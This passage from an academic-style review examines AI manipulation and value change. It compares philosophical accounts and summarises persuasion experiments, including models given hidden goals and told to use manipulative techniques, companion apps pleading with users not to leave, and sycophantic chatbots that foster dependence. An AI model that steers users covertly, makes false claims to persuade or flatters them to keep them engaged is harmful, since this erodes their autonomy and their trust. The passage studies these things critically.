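The accounts disagree about some cases that matter for AI systems. This table gives their verdicts on four of them.

| Case | Hidden influence | Faulty mental state | Four axes |
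|---|---|---|---|
| An open guilt trip | An attempt at most | Yes, if the guilt is undeserved | Low on covertness |
| A recommender without intentions that makes users predictable | Not by the system itself | Unclear | Covert, but incentive, intent and harm are uncertain |
| A chatbot that states only selected true facts | Yes, if it exploits a weakness covertly and on purpose | Yes, if they give a false impression | Covert, with the rest depending on training and results |
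| A companion app that pleads at goodbye | Yes, if the company planned it and the purpose is hidden | Yes, if there are no feelings to hurt | Partly covert, with an incentive if longer use earns reward |

Suppose a mother tells her adult son that if he loved her, he would come home for the holidays. He knows what she is doing and books a ticket anyway. Susser and colleagues suspect that people who use guilt this way are usually trying to hide their strategy and failing. They would say that the mother tried to manipulate her son but did not succeed, since he saw through it. That is an odd conclusion, because the guilt trip got her what she wanted. Franklin and colleagues call guilt trips a classic example of manipulation that the target can see.

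Carroll and colleagues suggest that influence is coercion if the person is aware of it and doesn't agree to it. But a son whose mother makes him feel guilty until he visits could have stayed at home without serious consequences, so this isn't coercion in the usual sense. Noggle's account works better because it depends on whether the son ought to feel guilty. If he visits every month and has to work this year, his guilt is misplaced and his mother has manipulated him. If he promised to come and is breaking his word to go to a party, she has reminded him of something true.

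Suppose the users of a video recommender gradually watch a narrower range of videos, which makes their next click easier to predict, and nobody at the company planned this. Under Susser and colleagues' definition, the software isn't a manipulator, because it has no intentions. The company might be one if it noticed the effect and deliberately kept it.

Noggle's account gives no clear answer on whether a recommender has manipulated a woman who has come to watch only true crime. She need not believe anything false, and calling her taste a defect would be presumptuous. It is clearer whether the recommender had an incentive to narrow her taste, because that depends on how far ahead it optimizes. A myopic recommender gains nothing by making her later reactions predictable, so any narrowing is a side effect. A recommender with a longer horizon could gain if predictable users watch more in total.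 Carroll and colleagues add that a company can bring back the long horizon by accident if it keeps retraining a myopic system and choosing the versions that earn the most.

The case of selected facts follows an example from Carroll and colleagues, in which someone stops a friend from flying by telling them about recent plane crashes. Here, a chatbot tells a person planning a trip about real crashes but never mentions that driving the same distance would be more dangerous. The person develops an exaggerated fear, which is a faulty mental state. If the chatbot selected the facts deliberately and the person doesn't notice, the selection is also hidden influence, and it exploits a common tendency to overrate vivid dangers.

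The two accounts can differ when selected facts lead to an accurate conclusion. Suppose a chatbot tells a smoker only about the dangers of smoking, because its developer wants people to quit. His fear is proportionate to the risk, so this isn't manipulation on Noggle's account. Susser and colleagues could still object if he thinks he is getting a balanced answer. Selecting facts can't be wrong in itself, since every answer leaves something out. A jury knows that a defence lawyer selects facts to help her client, but the smoker may not know that the chatbot is selecting facts to get him to quit.

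Akbulut and colleagues tested a similar situation. In one condition of their experiments, they gave the model a hidden goal and told it not to deceive people or invent facts. They did not ask it to use manipulative techniques, so they could check whether it would do so unprompted.

The companion app is a chatbot that acts as a friend. When a user says goodnight, it replies that it will be lonely and asks them not to go yet. The plea is as open as the mother's, but the user may not know why it appears. If the developer rewards longer conversations, the plea serves to prolong the conversation, which has nothing to do with anyone's loneliness. On Noggle's account, the user's guilt is misplaced if the app has no feelings, as most people assume. The user may lose ten minutes of sleep on a given night, but someone who gets the plea every night may start to arrange their evenings around it.

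Reminding users that they are talking to software may not help. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that people can become closely attached to a chatbot while knowing what it is, and that AI labels may even increase their trust. If so, a definition of manipulation that requires users to be unaware of the influence would miss much of what is worrying about companion apps. Noggle's account seems the best of the three for chatbots that appeal to emotions. It is weaker for recommender systems, which can change people's interests without causing any particular false belief or unsuitable emotion.

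### Whether a system without intentions can manipulate

Even among people, manipulation may not require conscious scheming, though the word usually suggests it. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who argues that people can manipulate others without being aware of any intention to do so, as long as they intend to get a result and are reckless about how they get it. For example, a man who sulks until his wife cancels her plans may sincerely believe that he is just upset.

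Baron's view fits companies well. A company that tells its engineers to increase viewing time, and doesn't check how the new system does this, intends a result and is reckless about the means. On this view, the company could be a manipulator even if no employee thought about exploiting anyone.

Researchers have proposed tests for intent that an AI system could meet without having a mind. In one that Carroll and colleagues describe, a system intends a result if it had other actions available, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. Foresight is hard to check in a language model, which has no separate list of predictions that an engineer can read. Establishing what the model foresees means interpreting its internal workings.

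Another proposal avoids this with a test of whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Suppose the developers of the companion app retrain it among users who leave sooner when it pleads. If the pleading fades, the app was pleading because of the effect this had on users. If the app had learned to plead only by imitating clingy characters in novels, and users' reactions had never been part of its training, it would keep pleading.

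Imitation can produce alarming behaviour. Krook recounts that in 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the journalist Kevin Roose that it loved him and encouraged him to leave his wife. It is hard to see what training reward could have favoured this. The model was probably continuing a kind of scene from its training text.

Training can keep a behaviour because the behaviour influences the people who supply the reward. When that influence also gets around their reasoning, the word "manipulation" seems justified, even without intention. A sceptic could object that manipulation without intention would include the weather, since a grey week can make people gloomy without their noticing, but the weather doesn't continue because it has that effect. Anyone who prefers to reserve the word for things with minds can instead call the design manipulative and blame the people who chose it.

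### Ammann's argument about changing values

Definitions of manipulation mostly concern decisions, such as whether to buy, vote or stay. Franklin and colleagues warn that these definitions can miss slower effects. A system might change someone's preferences without visibly affecting what they do until much later, when there may be no single message to object to.

Ammann starts from the change in values itself. She makes her argument in a series of essays, *The Value Change Problem*, and in a workshop paper, *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*.

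1. Human values are malleable.
2. Some changes of values are legitimate and others are not.
3. AI systems can affect which changes occur, and will become better able to do so.
4. Therefore, developers have to make sure that AI systems neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

For premise 1, Ammann distinguishes three kinds of value change. A person can replace one value with another, as when a meat-eater becomes convinced that animals matter morally. A person can add a value, as when someone who already prizes courage comes to prize compassion as well. And a person can refine a value they already have, as when someone who thought honesty meant saying nothing false comes to think that it also rules out misleading people with the truth.

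Her main argument for this premise is that people keep meeting situations they have never considered, and so have to form new attitudes. An opponent who says the attitude was there all along would have to accept that a child has a hidden opinion about everything they will ever encounter. Ammann also points out that the same early attitude can develop in different ways. A child who hates violence may grow up to be a pacifist, or to support a strong state that keeps the peace by force.

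A more serious objection is that only shallow values change. Someone who loses interest in a yellow box after learning that it contains no chocolate still likes chocolate. Similarly, someone who learns to love poetry may have valued pleasure all along and only found a new source of it. Ammann replies that we can always invent a deeper, constant value to explain away a change, so such explanations are uninformative. This doesn't prove that no constant values exist, but her argument doesn't depend on such a proof. Even if some very general aim stayed the same, people would still have reason to care how a system changes the values they live by.

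Premise 2 is about how a person's values changed, regardless of what the new values are. Ammann borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it concerns the procedures of political institutions. Whether a government was fairly elected is a separate question from whether it governs well. Changes in values are judged by their process because a person whose values change also changes the standard they judge by, so it is unclear which standard should decide whether the new values are better.

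She compares two people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening to jazz until he loves it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Both end up with the same taste, but almost anyone would say that something went wrong only in Elsa's case.

Ammann attributes the difference to self-determination. A change is more legitimate the more the person directed it and the more they could still slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up after any concert. The cult worked to take that ability away from Elsa, even if she went to the first meeting freely.

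A third character, Finley, becomes obsessed with jazz within weeks of an AI recommender showing them many videos about it. They never set out to like jazz, and the company chose its algorithm for commercial reasons. But nobody drugged them, and they can close the app. Ammann considers this influence only partly legitimate. The example also illustrates premise 3, because AI systems affect values as other influences do, by affecting what people see, try and think about. How strongly they do so is an empirical question.

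### Causing bad changes and preventing good ones

Ammann links the danger of illegitimate change to prediction. A company that predicts what people want can improve its results by studying them more closely or, if it has enough power over what they see, by steering them towards wanting what it predicted. She gives the example of an assistant that gets better at guessing its owner's dinner by narrowing their tastes to burgers and fries. This can happen without malice, because the assistant makes fewer mistakes when its owner stops trying new dishes.

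A myopic system, however, can't plan to make its user more predictable, and clickbait may get a click now but make the user's later behaviour harder to predict. Ammann acknowledges that the pressure to make users predictable comes partly from the business around the system.

The opposite failure is a system that leaves people's values as they are and gives those values no way to develop. Ammann bases this worry on what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value collapse. People's values guide their attention, and when they express a value as a number, they start to overlook whatever the number leaves out. A student who aims at a high grade average may stop noticing whether she is curious about anything. She is then unlikely to discover that the average was a poor measure of what she wanted from her education.

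AI systems could make this worse by pursuing the number more efficiently. A manager who reads job applications himself may come across a strange one and realise that he has been looking for the wrong sort of person. Software that ranks applications by his original criteria will put the strange one at the bottom, where he won't see it. An assistant that suggests hobbies to fit its user's existing interests will seldom suggest one that would change those interests.

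It is less obvious that preventing a change in someone's values wrongs them, since nobody has a right to discover jazz. Ammann answers that a society that systematically kept people from developing new values would be oppressive, and that people who want this freedom for themselves have reason to want it for others. She also adapts John Stuart Mill's argument that people have so often been wrong about what is good that they should protect their ability to change their minds. These reasons are strongest against a system that people can't avoid, and weaker against a music app with a dull playlist.

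### Objections to the test of self-determination

The jazz cult may be a misleading example, because real cults are bad at keeping their members and ordinary groups change people's values all the time. Someone who joins a law firm, a church or a running club starts by imitating the other members and eventually shares their values. Few people choose this change deliberately. If it is still acceptable, critics can argue that legitimate change requires much less self-determination than Ammann supposes.

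One reply is that some of these everyday changes are not acceptable either. Governments have stirred up hatred of foreigners for their own ends, and being common doesn't excuse this. But the objection shows that the test can't require people to start every change themselves. Whether they can change course is a better guide. A new lawyer usually has friends outside the firm who will tell her if she has become hard to be around, and she can resign. An AI companion that replaced those friends would remove one way people notice such changes.

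Self-determination also comes in degrees, as Finley's case shows. Ammann accepts this and presents her account as a starting point. The test can still be used to compare designs. If two recommenders teach people to love jazz, the one that shows users how their viewing has shifted and lets them reset it leaves them more control. The test is less helpful to a regulator who needs to know how much control is enough.

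A series of free choices can also lead people to values they would have rejected at the start. Suppose someone is offered a million dollars to take a pill that makes them one per cent more murderous. A gentle person might accept, reasoning that the money would do more good than the pill would do harm. They would then be slightly more willing to take a second. Each step is voluntary, but the original person would be horrified by who they eventually become. The test therefore has to consider the whole path, not only whether the person agreed to each step.

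In other cases the test seems too strict. Some good changes require people to give up control for a time. For example, a patient may ask a clinic not to let him leave during withdrawal. Ammann accepts that requiring legitimacy will sometimes rule out changes for the better. In her view, a button that instantly made everyone peaceful would be illegitimate, because nobody could change course after someone pressed it. She thinks dropping the requirement would risk much worse outcomes.

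The deepest objection is that people with different ethical views disagree about which changes in values are corruption and which are improvement. If a chatbot's users gradually lose their religious faith, some observers will say the chatbot freed them, while others will say it ruined them. Judging how values were changed is supposed to avoid this disagreement, because both sides can agree that drugging or isolating people is wrong. But they may disagree about other parts of the process. For example, a community that thinks children should receive their faith from their parents will not accept self-determination as the measure of a good upbringing.

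Ammann's test therefore depends on a broadly liberal value of its own. Her arguments from freedom and from Mill support that value, but they will mostly convince people who are already liberals. Still, a disagreement about how much freedom people should have is narrower than one about everything worth valuing, and people with opposed beliefs often agree on rules against deceiving and trapping each other.

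### Consent, endorsement and experiences that change people

A simpler test would be to ask the person. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask users how much time they want to spend on it next month, or whether they approve of a change after it has happened. Two ideas from philosophy show the limits of such questions.

L. A. Paul's idea of a transformative experience concerns changes that people can't properly assess in advance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that such an experience teaches someone what something is like, which they could not have learned otherwise, and alters their core preferences or goals. Falling in love for the first time or becoming a parent can do both.

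Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman without children rates her present life at 7 out of 10 and expects that she would rate life as a parent at 5. If she has a child, her values will change, and she will rate parenthood at 9 and her old life at 4. She should not have a child if she goes by her earlier ratings, but she should if she goes by her later ones. Waiting for better information won't settle the question, because she can get the most important information only by becoming a parent, which will change her values.

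Paul suggests people facing such a choice can ask whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. That may be a sensible way to choose, but it is not the informed consent a patient gives to an operation.

Approval afterwards is no more reliable, because illegitimate changes can produce it too. Elsa would say she is grateful to the cult. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum gives a milder example of *value capture*, in which people come to value a measure for its own sake. Someone starts writing on the forum to share ideas and ends up caring instead about karma, the site's running score of votes. They would report being satisfied in a survey, even though the site's ready-made goal has replaced a purpose of their own.

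Agnes Callard's account of aspiration, by contrast, describes people who take part in their own transformation. An aspirant tries to acquire a value they only partly understand so far. Daniel at his early concerts is an example. He can't yet hear what is good about jazz, so he can't give the reasons a jazz lover would give. He acts on what Callard calls a proleptic reason, a partial grasp of something he expects to understand better later.

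Aspiration is a problem for any test that requires full information. Daniel doesn't know what he is agreeing to, yet his is a clear example of legitimate change. A system that respected only his informed preferences would never have played him jazz again after he fell asleep. It would also be a mistake to let a system override his boredom whenever it predicted that he would be glad later, since the cult could have made the same prediction about Elsa.

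Daniel's case differs because his grasp of the music grows as he goes along, and he can check at each stage whether his hunch was right. This suggests asking people repeatedly during a change whether they still want it, while they can still act on the answer, instead of relying on consent at the start or approval at the end. The same reasoning counts against the companion app. Saying goodnight is one of the moments when a user can step back, and a message that makes it harder to leave interferes with that check, even if the user later says they are glad they stayed.

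## How far AI systems have been shown to change people

Experiments can test premise 2, that AI systems can change what people state and what they value, but the answer depends on the kind of change. Suppose a woman discusses a tax on meat with a chatbot. She might come to believe that the tax would cut emissions, sign a petition for it, or start to prefer vegetarian food. She might also come to care about animals so much that it affects what she wears, how she votes and whom she admires. Only the last of these is a change in her values, and any of the four can happen without the others.

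Researchers have measured beliefs far more often than values. They can measure a change in belief simply by asking the same question before and after a conversation.

### Arguing people into political opinions

The largest experiments concern political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had 76,977 adults in the UK talk to one of 19 language models, each told to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which took nine minutes on average. Two versions of GPT-4o raised agreement by 8.6 and 11.8 points compared with a control group. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by a similar model.

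Tailoring arguments to each person, a common fear about chatbots, added less than half a point on average to their persuasive effect in these experiments. The researchers gave some models the participant's own explanation of their view, and trained others on data that included people's age, gender and politics. Telling the models to use facts and evidence helped more, producing an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were simply told to be as persuasive as possible.

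The instruction to use facts also led to more false claims. In fact-checking, 78% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were rated accurate under other instructions, compared with 62% under this one. The falsehoods don't seem to explain the persuasion, since a model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one that wasn't.

The team also trained a reward model to predict how much each candidate reply would change a participant's mind, and the chatbot sent the highest-scoring of at least 12. RLHF uses the same kind of reward model, but to predict approval instead of belief change. This method raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points on average.

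### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The humans included random crowdworkers, the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a person or an AI.

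The crowdworkers moved opinions by 4.7 points, the canvassers by 6.9, the tournament winners by 7.2 and the debaters by 8.3. The AI systems beat every group, by 4.6 to 8.2 points. Most of the debaters then returned for eight hours and used a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. They then moved opinions by 9.7 points, which was still 4.1 points less than the AI.

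The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed. Normally it replied in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. With these limits, the number of checkable claims it made also fell, from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

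It is hard to say whether this counts as rational persuasion. The AI offered reasons that participants could have rejected, but few people can assess 37 claims in 15 minutes, and participants were bad at spotting false ones. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had made things up.

Most of the persuasive effect faded within months. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The contest with human experts had a follow-up in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's remaining effect is small, but it came from one conversation with a stranger about a topic the participant hadn't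 raised. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

The persuasion experiments did not separate manipulative techniques from legitimate ones. Akbulut and colleagues tried to separate them in a study of Gemini 3 Pro. Their nine experiments, with 10,101 people in total, covered every combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India).

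In each experiment, about a third of participants talked to a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques, a condition called explicit steering. Another third talked to a model that had the same kind of hidden goal but was told not to deceive. The rest read information cards, which also favoured one side. Participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation or reading, and were then given choices that seemed to have real consequences.

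In the policy experiments, participants could sign a petition and give up part of a bonus of about $3 to a campaign group. In finance, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a real bonus of about $1 on the result. In health, they compared two supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that works fast but leaves people groggy and a slower one that doesn't, and could trade their bonus for a trial. The researchers had invented the groups, funds and supplements, and told participants so afterwards.

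The table shows how many people took each action. "Changed sides" counts only people who initially opposed the side the model or cards promoted. The percentages come from the study's counts.

| Outcome | Information cards | Hidden goal only | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
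| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. The odds of changing sides are the number of people who did so divided by the number who didn't. The ratio is the odds with the AI divided by the odds with the cards, so 1 means no difference. For explicit steering, the ratio was 2.10 in policy, 3.44 in finance and 1.42 in health. With only a hidden goal, it was 1.83, 3.05 and 0.79.

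The model also affected people who already leaned towards the option it was promoting. In finance, 17% of those who read cards became much more committed to the fund they had favoured, compared with 42% of those who used the model with only a hidden goal and 49% of those who used it with explicit steering. In health, the model with only a hidden goal strengthened people's views less often than the cards did.

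Actions changed less than beliefs. The differences in donations and in both health actions were small enough to be due to chance. In finance, more people staked their bonus, but the money went into whatever mix of funds they had chosen, so this may show confidence in their choice rather than obedience to the model.

Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, they were more willing to act, even though the model strengthened their beliefs less often. Tests on British or American volunteers may therefore not reliably predict how the same model affects people elsewhere.

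The researchers had another language model search the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. The model found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% with only a hidden goal. These counts are rough, because the model did well on clear examples but matched human labels on only 57% of difficult ones. Yet the two versions changed about the same share of minds on policy. Explicit steering had a clear advantage only in finance and health. In finance, it was better only at strengthening beliefs, while in health it was better both at strengthening people's views (59% against 50%) and at getting them to change sides.

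People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on sources such as the news. Appeals to guilt may put people off, or the model may use them when people are already resisting. The correlations can't distinguish these explanations.

The study also can't separate the effect of being steered from the effect of having a conversation, because its comparison group read cards instead of talking to a neutral chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that talking may have helped people understand the details of the funds. If so, part of the large effect in finance came from learning. The effect in health may have been weak partly because the cards there were written as reviews from a focus group, which were persuasive by themselves.

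### Action without a change of mind

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether talking to a chatbot makes people more likely to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

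The conversations' effect on opinions was almost unrelated to their effect on signatures, with a correlation of 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. Telling the model to give facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions. It was the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16 points. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause.

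The chatbot therefore mostly got people to do something they agreed with but might never have done otherwise. That may be harmless, or even welcome. But a system that treats behaviour as revealed preference would record a new signature as evidence of what the person wanted, even though the prompting did much to produce it.

Effects on charitable giving were also strong but brief. In the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and had either an AI or professional fundraisers ask them to donate it to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers by 7 pence. When participants got another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

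### Opinions picked up along the way

These chatbots were all instructed to persuade, which most chatbots aren't. But a writing assistant can influence people who have asked it only for help with wording. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them an assistant set up to suggest text favouring one side. The assistant changed both the opinions in the posts, as judged by 500 independent readers, and the opinions the writers gave in a survey afterwards.

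One possible explanation is that people infer what they think partly from what they have written. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) describes a later study in which most participants didn't notice a slanted assistant's influence and warnings didn't reduce it. The same suggestions had less effect when people only read them. Because researchers chose the slant, these experiments show what a biased assistant can do but don't measure how biased ordinary assistants are.

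A bias can also come from the users. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 people. In one task, participants glanced at 12 faces and judged whether the group looked more happy or more sad. They were slightly biased towards sad, choosing it about 53% of the time. An algorithm trained on their answers chose sad about 65% of the time. New participants who saw the algorithm's answers became more biased towards sad.

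Biases grew more in these loops than when people interacted only with each other, partly because the algorithm exaggerated them and partly because of how people regard AI. Participants were often unaware of the influence. An accurate algorithm, however, improved people's judgement.

Judging whether faces look sad differs from having a preference, because the task has a correct answer. But recommenders that learn from clicks have a similar feedback loop. The experiment shows that such a loop can amplify a small initial bias without anyone intending it. It doesn't show that tastes in music or politics grow the same way.

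### Experiments on real feeds

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta studied the recommenders on Facebook and Instagram by changing what some users saw. Andrew Guess and his colleagues recruited more than 20,000 users of each platform and gave some of them a chronological feed for three months, while the rest kept the usual ranked feed. Those with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of posts, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change. In a related experiment with some 23,000 Facebook users, Brendan Nyhan and his colleagues cut how much one group saw from like-minded sources by about a third, and found no measurable change in any of eight measures of political attitudes.

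These results are evidence against the idea that feeds easily reshape people's politics, but weaker evidence that feeds have never done so. Participants had used ranked feeds for years, their friends were still using them, and an election campaign was under way. Removing the algorithm for three months tests only whether its effects wear off quickly.

A 2023 experiment on X supports this caution. Germain Gauthier and his colleagues assigned users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards more conservative positions on some current issues, such as the war in Ukraine. Switching in the other direction had no comparable effect, possibly in part because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. Party allegiance, which is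 more settled than views on current issues, did not change in either group.

In 2025 Tiziano Piccardi and his colleagues reported an experiment they had run on X without the company's cooperation. Their browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or contempt for democratic rules, then moved those posts up or down the feed. For ten days during the 2024 US election campaign, 1,256 people used X with the extension, which left the order of posts unchanged for a comparison group. On a 100-point scale, people who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more felt about two points colder.

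The X experiment shows that a change in ranking can alter feelings within days, but the researchers deliberately moved the most inflammatory posts. A commercial feed ranks everything at once, and the effects may partly cancel out. Feelings about political opponents at the height of a campaign may also change more easily than most attitudes.

### Coming to prefer the chatbot

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) directly measured whether people would rather share an emotional experience with a person or an AI. In two experiments, participants recalled something that had recently affected them and chose a human or an AI listener. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation, so many got the listener they hadn't chosen.

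People rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had asked for an AI. But those who talked to the AI became more willing to choose it next time, including those who had wanted a person. Shi and colleagues then worked with OpenAI on a study in which 981 people talked to an AI for five minutes a day over 28 days. Their preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal.

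This may be ordinary learning. Someone who expects a chatbot to be useless and finds it helpful to talk to has reason to use it again, but they still want the same thing, which is to talk to someone who won't judge them. The shift away from people is harder to explain as learning, since a month with a chatbot doesn't teach people anything new about their friends. It might mean that confiding in a person now seems slower or riskier by comparison. Either way, what people said they wanted changed after they used the product, so a developer would get a different answer by asking them at the end of the month than at the start.

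### Change in values

Few experiments have measured values themselves. Rahman and colleagues used a standard questionnaire in which people rate how much they resemble someone who cares about, say, success or helping others. They asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. For the second of three dilemmas, some participants first used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The models had instructions to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any value. A comparison group read fixed text from the same models.

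After the conversations, participants gave more weight to personal interests, especially achievement and power, relative to concern for others and for social order. All three chatbots had a small to medium effect (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). The effect had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI.

Rahman and colleagues distinguish the values active during a decision from a person's underlying priorities, which usually change over years. Their result concerns the active values and fits the earlier finding that people construct preferences from whatever a question makes prominent. A brief shift can still matter, because someone may accept a job or end a relationship while it lasts.

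Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. Fifty-three people in Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. They then discussed some of the cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. Where the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and was 7.0 two weeks later. Where it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of cases they discussed with a neutral chatbot hardly changed.

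The title overstates what the experiment measured. The chatbot made the same people stricter about some acts and more lenient about others, so it changed their judgments of particular cases, but there is no sign that it changed a concern that guides them across situations. Their views on how severely to punish the offenders didn't change consistently either.

Chance could also explain some of the change in ratings. The chatbot argued for leniency when a rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below. Unusually high or low ratings tend to move towards the middle when people rate something again, so chance alone would push them in the direction the chatbot argued for. The neutral cases mixed high and low ratings, which could hide this drift. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled out this explanation, but a result from 53 people, only 26 of whom were in the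 comparison for strictness, needs repeating.

Longer studies have mostly measured outcomes other than changes in people's values. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed up with participants a year after a five-week experiment to find out what predicted problematic use of AI. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) had people give up AI for a time and found that they were still less lonely two weeks after the experiment ended. Neither study shows whether participants' values changed.

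A proper test would measure people's values, randomly assign some of those people to use an AI system heavily, and measure everyone's values again after a year or more. The comparison group would have to avoid AI at work, in search engines and on their phones throughout, which few people could do. Even then, the study could miss a shift that was too small to detect after one year but might be large after twenty.

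## Whose short-term interests reward manipulation

A system that can change what people want will not necessarily do so, and much depends on who gains from it. Premise 3 of the argument is that training and business reward whatever raises approval or use now. The business half is about who earns more when a conversation runs longer or a person changes their mind.

### Three interests

Suppose a man quarrels with his sister and then opens a chatbot, wanting to hear that he was right. The company that runs the chatbot wants him to come back tomorrow and eventually buy a subscription. An outside party, such as a political movement or a seller of self-help courses, might want to change how he thinks about family. All of these interests can conflict with his long-term interest in getting on with his sister.

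His wish for comfort and the company's wish to keep him using the chatbot reinforce each other. If the chatbot takes his side, he feels better and returns, so the company keeps that version. He then finds the chatbot easier to talk to than his sister, and goes to it sooner after the next quarrel. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes a similar loop, in which a chatbot's constant presence makes people rely on it emotionally, which keeps them using it. The evidence comes from 334 Reddit posts by people who feared they were addicted (UBC News, *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, 2026), so it doesn't show how common the loop is.

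The loop can make it hard for a company to change course. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less sycophantic than GPT-4o. Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026) describes a study in which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues examined Reddit posts. In the ChatGPT forum, the share of negative posts rose from 20% in the month before the release to 33% in the month after. OpenAI restored paying users' access to GPT-4o within days of the release.

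Reddit users are not typical customers, and some may have lost something that did them good. De Freitas thinks attachment to a chatbot can give people a sense of security. But the episode shows how a company can end up supplying validation because some of its paying customers have come to want it, without setting out to make anyone dependent.

### How time spent can rise while welfare falls

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show that a platform could harm its users even if it cared only about their happiness. They compare the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away.

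Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self, a conflict much like the one that quasi-hyperbolic discounting describes. The user looks at one item after another. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. Four numbers determine what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
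- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could have done in that time.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness.

A visit has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, the user gains *v* − *W* from each item, and this phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. After that, the user stays only for as long as each item hooks the impulsive self. This adds *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and the user loses *W* on each one. The expected length of a visit, *T*, and the user's expected welfare, *S*, are therefore

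$$T=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad S=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

If *S* would be negative, the reflective self stays away and both numbers are zero. The table shows four feeds, using the invented values *W* = 1 and *v* = 1.5.

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Items per visit | Welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hooks | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Some hooks | 0.9 | 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| Strong hooks | 0.9 | 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
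| Longer-lasting interest, no hooks | 0.923 | 0 | 13 | 6.5 |

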